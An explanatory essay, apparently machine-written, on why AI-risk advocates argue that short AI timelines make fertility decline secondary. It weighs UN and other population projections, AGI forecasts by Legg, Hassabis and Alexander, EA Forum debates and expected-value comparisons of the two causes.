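# Why AI-risk advocates argue that short AI timelines make fertility decline secondary

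## The two forecasts being compared: population decline and the arrival of advanced AI

Women in most countries now have too few children to replace their own generation. If that continues, the world's population will stop growing this century and then shrink. Some economists regard this decline as a serious danger. Pronatalists, who argue that society should help or encourage people to have more children, often go further and call it a leading threat to civilization, though not everyone who worries about the decline agrees.

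People who worry about advanced AI tend to answer that it will transform human affairs, or end them, well before a falling population does much harm. Many of them write on LessWrong and the EA Forum, online forums about AI, forecasting and how to do the most good. Some add that the danger from AI is so much larger that fertility should wait regardless of timing. The first argument depends on dates, so it helps to know what demographers and AI forecasters predict and how they arrive at their predictions.

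### How a low birth rate turns into a shrinking population

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Demographers calculate it by adding up this year's birth rates for women of every age. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journalist Derek Thompson that what matters in the long run is completed fertility, the number of children women have had by about age 50. For women now in their twenties, nobody will know that number for decades. Meanwhile, the total fertility rate can mislead, because it dips when women postpone having children, even if they end up with just as many.

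The replacement rate is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. In rich countries it is about 2.1 births per woman. It exceeds 2 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and a few girls die before they can have children. The rate is higher where more girls die young, so the global figure is somewhat above 2.1.

If a country's fertility rate settles at 1.4, compared with a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before. A generation of 100 people has about 67 children, 44 grandchildren and, after roughly ninety years, 30 great-grandchildren.

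The total population takes longer to respond, because the old people who die each year belong to earlier, smaller generations. Demographers call this delay population momentum. In the simplified country below, each generation was twice the size of the one before until the fertility rate fell to 1.4. Three generations are alive at any time.

| | Old people | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
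| Before the fall | 25 | 50 | 100 | 175 |
| One generation later | 50 | 100 | 67 | 217 |
| Two generations later | 100 | 67 | 44 | 211 |
| Three generations later | 67 | 44 | 30 | 141 |

The population first grows by about a quarter, even though every couple is already having too few children to replace themselves. It then hardly changes for a generation before dropping by a third. By the last row, the number of children has fallen 70 percent, while the total population is only a fifth below where it began. Real countries change less abruptly, but in the same order. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that a population typically keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after its fertility rate drops below replacement.

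### When world population peaks

The standard population projections come from the United Nations, which updates them every two years, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). A new edition would therefore be due in 2026, but in late October of that year the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report and listed no successor. In the 2024 edition, the United Nations projected that world population would grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The data site Voronoi gives the peak year as 2084.

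That date has been moving closer. The UN's 2019 projections still showed growth in 2100, while its 2022 projections put the peak in 2086. Other forecasting groups already expected an earlier peak. *With a Whimper* (2023), by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, reports that the research institute IIASA put it in the 2070s and the health-statistics institute IHME in the 2060s.

Fernández-Villaverde expects an even earlier peak, with the world's population starting to fall in about 2055. He told Thompson that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023, for the first time in human history, though better data might shift the year to 2022 or 2024. He and the economist Patrick Norrick have since published *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), which fits a statistical model to 236 countries and territories since 1950 to separate global changes in fertility from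 those specific to each country. They found 219 country-specific trends pointing down and none levelling off. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026), in *新研究* ("New study"), reported that they project a peak of 9 billion people in 2056.

So the two peaks are nearly thirty years and more than a billion people apart. The two sides also differ by nearly thirty years on when fertility falls below replacement. Mal James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*, gives the UN's date as around 2050 and Fernández-Villaverde's as 2023. Part of that gap probably depends on which replacement rate is used. Both sides use a current world fertility rate of about 2.2, which is above the rich-country replacement rate of 2.1 but may already be below the true world figure, because many girls still die young. Fernández-Villaverde also says that his own path almost exactly matches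 the UN's low-fertility scenario, so he disagrees with the UN's central scenario.

The UN has a good record of projecting total population. Geruso and Spears point out that its 1990 projection for 2025 missed by only 3.6 percent. But totals are easy to predict a few decades ahead because most of the people counted are already alive. Births are harder to predict. Thompson notes that UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, and the country recorded 230,000. Such errors barely affect the world total at first but compound over time, which is a reason to take the earlier peak seriously. Still, forecasters commonly expect a peak before 2100, and the dispute is about when it will come. The UN demographer John Wilmoth put the chance of a peak this century at about 80 percent in IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*.

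### The centuries after the peak

The worry is depopulation, a decline that continues generation after generation. People would hardly notice if the world's population peaked at 10.3 billion and drifted down to 10.2 billion. The best-known attempt to quantify depopulation is by Geruso and Spears, who followed the UN's central projection to 2100 and then assumed that every country would converge, over a few decades, on a total fertility rate of 1.66, the US rate in 2020. That is higher than the current rate in Europe or East Asia, and higher than the current US rate, which Fernández-Villaverde puts at about 1.57.

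In that scenario, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so about four fifths of all human births would already have happened. Births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to about 20 million a year by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century.

Any fertility rate held below replacement produces exponential decline, so the exact rate matters less than which side of replacement the world settles on. Births drop below 20 million a year in 2495 at 1.8 children per woman, in 2345 at 1.66, and in 2240 at 1.2. Each of these scenarios leaves 20 or 30 billion births still to come.

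The forecast that world fertility will fall below replacement is much more certain than the forecast that it will stay there for three centuries. Geruso and Spears looked at the 27 countries with reliable records where completed fertility has ever fallen below 1.9, counting women born since 1950, and found none where it has climbed back above 2. They also cite the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková, who give a 90 percent chance that world fertility remains below replacement through 2300. Geruso and Spears doubt that high-fertility religious groups will reverse the trend, since fertility in such groups is falling too and many of their children leave. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick likewise see no economic force that pushes fertility back to 2.1.

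These are good reasons to expect low fertility for the next several decades, but weaker reasons to expect it in 2300. Each of the 27 countries provides a few decades of evidence, from a period when much the same social changes were reaching all of them, and nobody has a well-supported theory of why fertility is falling that could be used to project it ten generations ahead. Geruso and Spears concede this, calling depopulation a risk that deserves research and saying there is "something silly" about following the curve down forever.

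People who fear population decline cite three harms. The nearest is a shortage of workers to support retirees. *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (Vesti.az, 2026) reported a US Census Bureau projection that the number of people over 65 will rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion by 2060, with fewer people of working age for each of them. A slower harm is the loss of innovation. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones argued that living standards stagnate in standard growth models when ever fewer people are looking for new ideas. The most distant harm is that a smaller population would be less able to protect itself from catastrophes. In an illustration from Geruso and Spears, a world of 10 billion people could raise more money to deflect an asteroid with a 0.1 percent tax than a world of 10 million, equally rich per person, could with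 a 50 percent tax.

### What the AI forecasters are predicting

Thompson reports that Fernández-Villaverde ended a recent lecture with the line "Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning". Deep learning is the technique behind modern AI. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write in their conclusion that AI could change everything they have described, but they do not try to say when.

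Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, although forecasters' definitions vary a good deal. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, a company could build AGI some time before it transformed society. An AI timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive. Properly it is a probability distribution, with some chance assigned to next year, some to the 2040s and some to never, but people often shorten it to a single date.

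Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has made one of the most prominent recent forecasts of advanced AI. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. It need not match the rarest human achievements, such as a new theory in physics.

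Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, expects AGI within two to three years. The French outlet 24matins, in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), traced the forecast to an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* and gave the years as 2028 or 2029. Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg does. According to Tasneem Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" that a system would pass if it could work out general relativity after training only on what people knew in 1911. A system could meet Legg's minimal definition and still fail that test. The forecasts are therefore fairly consistent, with the easier target coming first, but they are not independent estimates of the same event. Hassabis's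 forecast also has no stated probability.

Both men also help lead a company that is trying to build the advanced AI they are forecasting. That is a reason for caution, though perhaps a weaker one than it used to be. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

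### The dates side by side

| Event | Forecast | Time from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility falls below replacement | 2023 (Fernández-Villaverde) or around 2050 (UN) | Already past, or about 25 years |
| "Minimal AGI" | 65 percent chance before 2028 (Legg) | About 1 year |
| AGI | 2028 or 2029 (Hassabis) | 2 to 3 years |
| World population peaks | 2056 (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick) or 2084 (UN) | 30 to 58 years |
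| Births fall below 20 million a year | 2345, at 1.66 children per woman (Geruso and Spears) | About 320 years |

More cautious forecasters expect advanced AI to take a few decades, rather than the few years Legg and Hassabis expect. Most of the demographic effects still come later than that, and the ones that could threaten civilization come centuries later. The effects of ageing are an exception because they have already begun, so they precede advanced AI even if it arrives within five years. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that Philadelphia is closing primary schools for lack of children, and that in Spain the taxes needed to pay for pensions have helped turn younger right-wing voters toward a radical party.

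The table also leaves out how slowly any remedy would work. Momentum delays the effects of a rise in fertility as well as a fall. Geruso and Spears use this point against people who welcome smaller families as a climate policy. They argue that countries mean to stop adding carbon to the atmosphere by about 2050, and a change in birth rates now would barely alter the population by then. The same reasoning applies to AI. A government that raised its country's birth rate tomorrow would have no extra workers until the mid-2040s and no extra scientists until around 2050. Even if advanced AI arrived fifteen years later than Hassabis predicts, those children would not yet have finished school.

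## The argument that AI will arrive before population decline matters

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the timing argument in a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*. Most of the post answers demographic worries on their own terms, but Alexander then admitted that his real argument was that "2100 is not a real year". He expected a technological singularity before then, a change so deep that it is pointless to speculate about what follows. He thought AI would probably cause it, and that genetic engineering for higher intelligence would if AI did not. He put the chance that neither would at 5 to 10 percent.

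A LessWrong reader made a more careful version of the argument in reply to the pronatalist Malcolm Collins. Collins had shared a document on why collapsing birth rates are probably a big deal, "assuming we solve AI alignment", meaning that developers can make AI that reliably does what they intend or what is good for people. The reader replied that long-term problems hardly matter if AI comes soon, both because AI might kill everyone and because "aligned AIs solve such issues just as fast". The reader thought such problems were worth worrying about only if AI was delayed.

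Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive within decades.
2. Most of the harm from population decline comes later than that.
3. If AI goes badly, birth rates will be irrelevant, and if it goes well, AI will remove the harm.

Low birth rates therefore matter only in the delayed-AI case, where transformative AI does not arrive before population decline does serious harm. The probability of that case is p.

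Alexander's 5 to 10 percent only approximates p, because it leaves out futures in which genetic engineering transforms the world and AI does not, and because it runs to 2100, by which time some of the harm will be decades old. He gave more detailed estimates in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He then adds a "diffusion gap" between when AI could do those jobs and when it actually does half of them, since companies have to adopt it and regulators have to allow it. He gives even odds that the gap will be shorter than ten years.

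Together, those numbers imply very roughly even odds that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by 2045, although Alexander thinks a faster scenario is most likely. His estimates therefore put p somewhere near a half for a harm that arrives in the mid-2040s, even though he doesn't think underpopulation belongs near the top of anyone's worries. Because p is much smaller for a harm that arrives in 2200, the argument gets stronger the further away the harm is.

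### The harm that has already begun

Some of the demographic forecasts in Alexander's 2022 post now look outdated. He expected world population to keep growing for another 80 years, longer than even the UN now projects, and China to have 800 million people in 2100. The economist Noah Smith's *Let's save the human species!* (Noahpinion, January 2026) cites Fernández-Villaverde's calculation that China would eventually shrink to about 625 million people even if births stayed at 7.92 million a year. Births will probably fall further. But even the earliest projected peak in world population comes well after the dates that most AI forecasters give for AI's arrival, so these corrections alone do not change which is expected first.

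A stronger objection is that the harm begins before the population peaks. In *Against "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries"*, the actuary Mary Pat Campbell replied to Alexander that slow population growth is already a problem because pension systems rely on a growing number of taxpayers. US Social Security pays retirees largely from a tax on current wages, with workers and employers each paying 6.2 percent. Campbell expected its trust fund to run out in about a decade. Many public pension funds fell short even though governments made the full contributions their actuaries requested, because the actuaries had assumed that the tax base would grow.

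Campbell also described cities that had already lost many of their taxpayers. Detroit cut payments to retirees. In Prichard, Alabama, pensioners went more than a year without being paid, and a few killed themselves. Both cities shrank mainly because people moved away, so they are evidence of what happens when a tax base shrinks, not of the effects of low birth rates in particular.

Campbell is right that some of the harm comes before AI, but more births would not prevent it. The extra children would not start work until long after Campbell's date for the trust fund, and until then workers would have more people to support. Later retirement, higher taxes, lower pensions and immigration could all take effect in time. More births help only with harms that come after about 2050, and on Alexander's estimates there is at least a 75 percent chance that AGI will exist before a child conceived today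 gets a first job.

### Elon Musk's two predictions

Elon Musk, who has founded AI companies, warns about falling birth rates and also predicts that AI will soon surpass humanity. In 2022 he called a collapsing birth rate "the biggest danger civilization faces by far", in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). In 2025 he told Fox News that unless birth rates change "civilization will disappear", according to NewsNation's *Musk says 'civilization will disappear' unless birth rates change*. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030, as the World Economic Forum (2026) reported.

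Critics say Musk is inconsistent to worry about a population decline that takes centuries when he expects AI smarter than all humans combined within four years. They can make this argument even if AI takes forty years instead of four and world population falls to a few billion in one century instead of two. AI would still arrive in 2066, sixty years before the population reached that level in 2126.

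Some of these critics also greatly overestimate how many people would be left after 200 years if every country had South Korea's fertility rate. They claim more than 2 billion. South Korean women have about 0.75 children each, so each generation is about 36 percent the size of the one before. Over 200 years, or about six generations, that would reduce 8.2 billion people to roughly 17 million. Shorter generations would bring the figure closer to 10 million, and population momentum would raise it somewhat, but no plausible assumption raises it to 2 billion. The world's population would fall below 2 billion within about a century.

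The timing argument mostly holds after the correction. A century from now is still 2126, and it is an extreme assumption that the whole world would have South Korea's fertility rate. But population size is a poor measure of harm. In that scenario, people over 60 would outnumber those aged 20 to 60 before the total population had halved. A much smaller population might also lose practical industrial knowledge that was never written down, and caring for the old would leave fewer people free to do research. If these problems began around 2050, they would come before AI in the generous 2066 version but after it on Musk's own forecast. The critics are therefore right about Musk, but someone who expects AI in the 2060s could worry about birth rates without contradiction.

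### Whether AI can replace missing workers

The third premise holds only if AI that goes well removes the harm from population decline. On the shortage of workers, Alexander argues that this worry is the opposite of the worry that machines will cause mass unemployment, because a labour shortage pushes wages up and mass unemployment pushes them down. "You really have to choose one or the other," he writes, and he is more worried about unemployment.

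This argument is right about how much an economy can produce. If machines can do nearly every job, a shortage of workers cannot cause a shortage of goods and services. But AI may not reach every job at the same time. It could put office staff out of work years before robots can lift a frail patient out of bed. Care homes would then be short of staff even while accountants were unemployed.

Pensions are a separate problem because taxes on wages fund programs such as Social Security. If AI takes over many jobs, wages and the revenue from taxing them may fall even as the country gets richer. A government could then face mass unemployment and a pension crisis at the same time. The country would have the wealth to cover the shortfall, but the government would have to pass a law taxing profits or capital instead.

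Smith lists "Robots will make human workers unnecessary anyway" among six things people tell themselves to cope with falling birth rates, and he rejects it for two reasons. One is that nobody knows whether it is true, since AI does some things very well and others poorly, and it would be foolish to rely entirely on that changing. Defenders of the timing argument can accept this, because it describes the delayed-AI case, and would disagree only about how large p is.

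His other reason is that replacing all human labour would itself be a disaster. It could create a huge dispossessed class almost overnight, and competition from AI for electricity, land and water could raise prices until people starved unless governments redistributed income. This is a serious objection to the idea that people will automatically be well off if AI works as intended, but it is a weaker argument for having more children, since a larger population in that future would mean more people without an income.

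### Whether AI can replace missing researchers

The slower harm from population decline is the loss of new ideas. Charles (Chad) Jones explained the mechanism in GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*. Only one person can eat an apple, but a billion people can use calculus without using it up. Each new idea can therefore raise everyone's income, and average income depends on the total stock of ideas. People produce ideas, so growth depends on how many people are looking for them.

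In the simplest version, the growth rate of income per person is proportional to the population. If the population shrinks by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate falls by the same percentage, and total future growth is finite. Average income levels off at e^(g/η) times its present level, where g is today's growth rate and η is the yearly rate of population decline. With growth of 2 percent and a population falling by 1 percent a year, that is e², or about 7.4 times today's income.

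Chad Jones also considers models in which each discovery makes the next one harder to find. In a simplified form of the model, the ceiling on income becomes (1 + βg/η)^(1/β), where β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. With β at 3, an illustrative value, income never doubles. He calls this outcome the "empty planet".

Alexander accepts that population decline would slow innovation but thinks the effect matters little this century. He estimates that ideas are getting harder to find so quickly that science slows about tenfold per century unless the number of researchers grows. If innovation will fall to 10 percent of its present rate by 2100 anyway, a 30 percent population decline would lower it to 7 percent. This argument seems fair for 2100 but is less convincing for later centuries, when the population decline would be far larger.

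If AI can do research itself, the number of researchers would depend on how many machines people build rather than on birth rates. At the same webinar, Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, showed that fully automated research could in theory make growth accelerate without limit. Machines would have to be able to do every essential task, and discoveries would have to make later discoveries easier. Jones doubts both conditions. He compared research to fishing in a pond, where better fishermen are no help once the fish are gone. He also said that computers have improved rapidly for decades without speeding up economic growth, perhaps because the slowest essential task limits it.

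If some of those slow tasks still need people, AI could make population decline more harmful. Spears made this point to the journalist James Pethokoukis. When AI makes each person more productive, he said, it is "all the bigger loss to have fewer people". The loss matters much less when AI does the work in their place.

| | Ideas from 100 researchers | Ideas from 70 researchers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
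| No AI | 100 | 70 | 30 (30%) |
| AI as complement: triples each person's output | 300 | 210 | 90 (30%) |
| AI as substitute: adds the work of 900 researchers | 1,000 | 970 | 30 (3%) |

If AI complements researchers, each missing researcher means three fewer ideas instead of one, so Spears is right about the size of the loss. But 70 researchers with AI still produce twice as much as 100 without it. Most people who use the timing argument mean that life will not get worse than it is today, and by that standard even this case is reassuring. Spears objects to that standard. He told Pethokoukis that what matters is whether progress is as fast as it could be, and that people should not settle for "good enough". If AI instead substitutes for researchers, the loss is small by either standard, and the country could make it up by running a few more machines.

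The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI systems proved several famous open problems in mathematics, work that until recently only a handful of people could have attempted. This looks much more like AI replacing mathematicians than helping them work faster. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof without anyone having to run a clinical trial or build a factory. In most other sciences, experiments could easily become the slow task that Ben Jones described.

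The effects on the wider economy are much harder to see. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, wrote in November that signs of higher productivity from AI are "debatable and not large", though he believes a small increase has begun. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work finished in June, also found small effects so far. They noted that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and attributed the recent rise in US productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

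These findings are compatible with the mathematical results. A model can be capable of a job long before companies reorganize to use it, so Alexander estimates the two dates separately. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence against AGI by 2034, though they give more reason to doubt that the harms of population decline will disappear in the year AGI arrives. An ageing country needs AI working in its hospitals and tax offices, and that will probably take years longer.

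### Whether AI would raise or lower birth rates

Even an AI that did all the work could not replace everything a larger population provides. Spears pointed out to Pethokoukis that people also help one another by wanting the same things. A company will develop a treatment for a rare disease only if enough patients need it, though AI could reduce this problem by making treatments cheaper to develop. Spears also values more people getting to live good lives, and AI could prevent that loss only by leading people to have more children.

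AI might also raise birth rates. Machines that could reliably feed, teach and watch over children would remove much of the work that discourages people from having them. In some countries fertility falls as income rises, then picks up again among the very rich, who can pay other people to do the tedious parts of childcare. AI could give ordinary families similar help. Artificial wombs would remove the burden of pregnancy, and a government that wanted more citizens could in principle combine them with automated nurseries. Nobody has shown that any of this would work. Smith wants a large research programme on fertility to study the effect of AI nannies, among other questions. Musk predicted on X that AI will increase the birth rate, adding "we're gonna program it that way", according to Futurism. If he is right, that would further weaken his claim that low birth rates are the biggest danger.

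AI might equally push birth rates down by offering entertainment and artificial companions that people prefer to the effort of finding a partner and raising a family. People who blame modern technology for low fertility often point to the Amish, who avoid much of it and have about seven children per family. But the Amish also have religious reasons for large families, so their example can't isolate the effect of technology. And US fertility was already close to replacement in the 1930s, long before video games or smartphones.

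In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner doubts that anyone can forecast how AI will affect fertility. He considers three futures: AI progress slows sharply, AI reaches human level and robots do almost all jobs, or superintelligence changes the world in ways he cannot imagine. Even in the second, he says, people might have so many enjoyable things to do that fertility drops further, or they might no longer need jobs and make large families the centre of their lives. He has "absolutely no idea" which would happen. His "event horizon" is the point beyond which AI makes such forecasts nearly impossible.

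This uncertainty supports the timing argument by giving another reason to doubt forecasts that extend today's low fertility to 2300. But it also makes AI a less promising solution for people who, like Spears, care about how many lives there are. For them, the birth rate would matter as much as it does now, even if machines did all the work.

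## The argument that AI risk outweighs fertility decline as a priority

Someone can accept that falling birth rates will do serious harm and still think the next hour or dollar should go to AI risk. This claim depends only on whether work on AI risk does more good than work on fertility. Unlike the timing argument, it doesn't require AI to arrive before the population shrinks.

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited time and money, usually compare causes on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve. Neglectedness is how little other people are doing about it, which matters because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth million. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of the good that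 one more dollar would do.

AI-risk advocates argue that AI is the more important problem because it could cause human extinction by 2100, while low birth rates could not. In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (2024), the economist Kevin Kuruc cites a forecasting tournament in which generalist forecasters with strong track records put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and specialists put it at 6 percent. Both groups attributed nearly all of that risk to human causes, which include AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war.

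Neither problem is easy to solve. Birth rates in China under the one-child policy followed much the same path as in neighbouring countries that had no such policy, and cash payments to parents have had small effects. AI risk may be no easier to reduce, and progress on it is harder to measure than a change in birth rates, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

Whether fertility decline is neglected depends on whose spending is counted. Governments spend heavily on families, but few philanthropists fund work on birth rates. One exception was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, better known for funding work on AI risk, which gave $482,000 in 2022 to Pronatalist.org, Malcolm and Simone Collins's organization.

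### The debate on the EA Forum

That same year the Collinses proposed on the EA Forum that effective altruists adopt demographic collapse as a cause. They thought it unusually tractable because a few determined families could solve it. They wrote that if one family had eight children in every generation for eleven generations, its descendants would outnumber everyone alive today. The arithmetic is right (8^11 is about 8.6 billion), but the scenario requires every descendant to make the same choice for about three centuries.

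Readers criticized the post sharply, in part for its claims about genetics and culture. Others objected on timing, including one who called the long-run decline irrelevant because transformative AI was less than 20 years away. The Collinses answered that people could say the same about almost any problem, such as climate change. The objection does apply that widely, but that doesn't make it wrong. If AI will soon be able to reverse climate change, slow-acting climate projects are worth less too. The Collinses had already granted part of the objection in the post, writing that demographic collapse won't matter if nobody solves AI alignment.

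A larger debate followed in 2025, when Spears and Geruso published *After the Spike*, a book arguing against depopulation. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell reviewed it on the forum and urged everyone to buy it. Readers then rated how strongly they agreed that depopulation is bad.

Several readers marked that they disagreed because they saw depopulation as less important or less urgent than other problems. One thought it deserved more attention than most political news and wanted it to get more mainstream funding, but without taking money from AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty. Another preferred to wait, pointing out that even in pessimistic forecasts world population doesn't fall back to its 1960 level until well after 2100, and expected the problem to be fairly easy to solve by then. A third wanted to deal with climate change first.

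Chappell himself had called below-replacement fertility "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". A demographic paper, *Human Extinction* (2025), calls a return to replacement fertility implausible and predicts extinction in much less than 10,000 years. In *If something can’t go on forever, it will stop*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2025), applied the rule in his title to the book's projection. Forum commenters made a similar objection in more detail, arguing that a population small enough to be at risk would live in a society so different from today's that there is no reason to expect the same birth rates. They added that for extinction to occur, every group would have to stay below replacement, because any group that didn't would eventually make up most of the population.

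Chappell replied that birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, though he conceded that this was the weakest point in the case for outright extinction. He added that humanity could still lose much of its potential if only illiberal and anti-scientific groups survived.

The objectors have the stronger argument. In Geruso and Spears's scenario of 1.66 children per woman, births fall by about a fifth each generation and reach 20 million a year in 2345. Falling to 1,000 a year would then take roughly another 1,200 years, or about forty generations. A lasting recovery in any sizeable group during that time would end the decline.

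### An expected-value comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that human extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units and that there is a 10 percent chance that AI causes it. Solving AI risk is then worth 100 units. Suppose also that a permanent population decline would be just as bad, and that if AI is delayed, there is a 20 percent chance of such a decline without extra effort. Solving low fertility is worth 200 units in that case and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 200 × p, where p is the probability that AI is delayed.

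A donor also needs to know what share of each problem a given sum would solve, which depends on how tractable and neglected the problem is. The table sets the value of AI-risk work at 100 throughout and scales the other values to match.

| p | AI-risk work | Fertility work, if a dollar solves an equal share | If it solves ten times the share | If it solves a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
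| 5% | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

If a dollar makes equal progress on both problems, spending it on AI risk is worth ten times as much as spending it on fertility when p is 5 percent, five times as much at 10 percent, and the same at 50 percent. If a dollar makes ten times as much progress on fertility as on AI risk, the two are worth the same at 5 percent. If it makes a tenth as much, AI risk is the better use of the money even at 50 percent.

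Moving p from 5 to 50 percent changes the value of fertility work tenfold, but the cost of an extra birth may vary much more. One forum writer noted that a malaria charity could save a life in Nigeria for about $3,100, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the cost of one extra American birth through direct subsidies at around $300,000. Changing a rule might cost far less. By one estimate, US car-seat laws prevent about 8,000 births a year, partly because many cars can't fit three child seats in the back. Saving that many lives through the malaria charity would cost about $25 million a year. For someone who values a new life as much as a saved one, a successful campaign to relax the laws could therefore cost millions and still compete with the charity. This comparison doesn't subtract the children whose lives the seats save.

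So a pronatalist with one very cheap policy could have a better case than someone with a large budget for baby bonuses and a much higher estimate of p. The comparison also depends on how much would be lost if AI caused extinction. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who work on existential risk overstate the value of reducing it, partly because they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. If those dangers carried a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average, even if it survived AI.

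Thorstad also faults these calculations for neglecting how populations change. Some of them assume an enormous future population, but Geruso and Spears project fewer than 30 billion more births. Preventing extinction saves fewer future lives if few people would be born, so low fertility reduces the value of work on AI risk. This objection matters less to people who worry about AI mainly because it might kill the 8 billion people already alive.

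### Reasons to work on fertility anyway

Even when p is low, diminishing returns are a reason to hedge by funding some fertility work. Once the most promising AI-risk projects have enough money, the next dollar may do more good on a cheap fertility project. A weaker argument for hedging is that people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and Chappell writes that "we surely don't want to gamble the future of civilization" on AI filling the void. But the table already accounts for that possibility by multiplying the benefit of fertility work by p, so it can't be counted again.

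A society can also work on both problems even if a particular donor should pick one, because different people control different resources. A demographer may have little to offer an AI laboratory, and a finance ministry that cuts child benefits is unlikely to spend the savings on AI safety. The commenter who wanted more mainstream money for work on depopulation, but none taken from AI risk, was therefore consistent.

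Another reply is that waiting does harm because low birth rates reinforce themselves. In the forum debate, one participant argued that as births fall, policy and culture become less supportive of parents, which makes having children less attractive. Parents become a smaller share of voters, so governments move more money from the young to the old and have less reason to allow family-sized housing. Young couples also have fewer small cousins, nieces and nephews around them and may stop thinking of children as a normal part of life.

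This is plausible, and it fits the lack of recoveries in Geruso and Spears's 27 countries. But that record doesn't show that low fertility keeps itself low, since whatever first lowered birth rates may have continued. A smaller population may also raise birth rates by leaving more land and housing for each family.

Waiting has a downside even without any feedback. Spears and Geruso argue that the longer the world takes to return to replacement fertility, the smaller the population it will settle at, possibly by billions of people. Chappell accepts that delay would mean many fewer people get to live, but doubts that the population would stay smaller permanently. If societies learned how to raise birth rates, he says, they could raise them above replacement. He therefore considers the loss from waiting a few decades recoverable, unlike extinction.

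The most basic reply is that human lives are valuable in themselves, so nothing AI produces can replace them. Spears and Geruso ask people who think the world had enough people at half its present population to imagine that half the people they love had never existed. They wouldn't know whom they were missing, but most people are glad that those extra lives happened. Chappell adds that this doesn't give anyone a duty to have children, just as donating a kidney is good but not required.

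Some readers rejected this view because they think ethics concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway. Others worried about suffering. One pointed out that doubling the population would raise the number of people living with depression from 280 million to 560 million and double the demand for factory-farmed meat. People who value extra lives have a strong reason to raise birth rates, but they have the same reason to prevent extinction, which would end all future births.

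The argument also depends on whether extra births today lead to a larger population later. Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that in standard population models, some other projects do at least as much long-term good per dollar as preventing extinction. A forum summary, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, illustrates this with a disaster that kills half of humanity. If the population eventually recovers, the loss is temporary, and no other kind of project can beat preventing extinction. But if culture determines family size regardless of wages or wealth, every later generation is half as large as it would have been.

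The effects of extra births could last in the same way. A 1 percent increase in population now would make every later generation 1 percent larger, which is worth as much as raising humanity's chance of survival from 90 percent to 90.9 percent. But that increase would require about 82 million extra births, which would cost around $25 trillion at $300,000 each, or about $250 billion even at $3,100 each. Advocates of AI-risk work would expect to reduce the risk by a similar amount for far less.

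Advanced AI could also break the link between births now and population later. A 2022 assessment on the forum gave better than even odds that humans will be able to create artificial people, such as simulated minds, within a thousand years. Their number would depend little on how many babies were born in the 2020s. The assessment concluded that more births would be good but the benefits looked orders of magnitude smaller than those of the top causes.

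### Whether more people would only bring danger sooner

Kuruc, who helped Spears and Geruso with their research and agrees with their main claims, has also raised an objection to fertility work. He has developed a model, more recently with the economist Loren Fryxell, in which a larger population may do no good.

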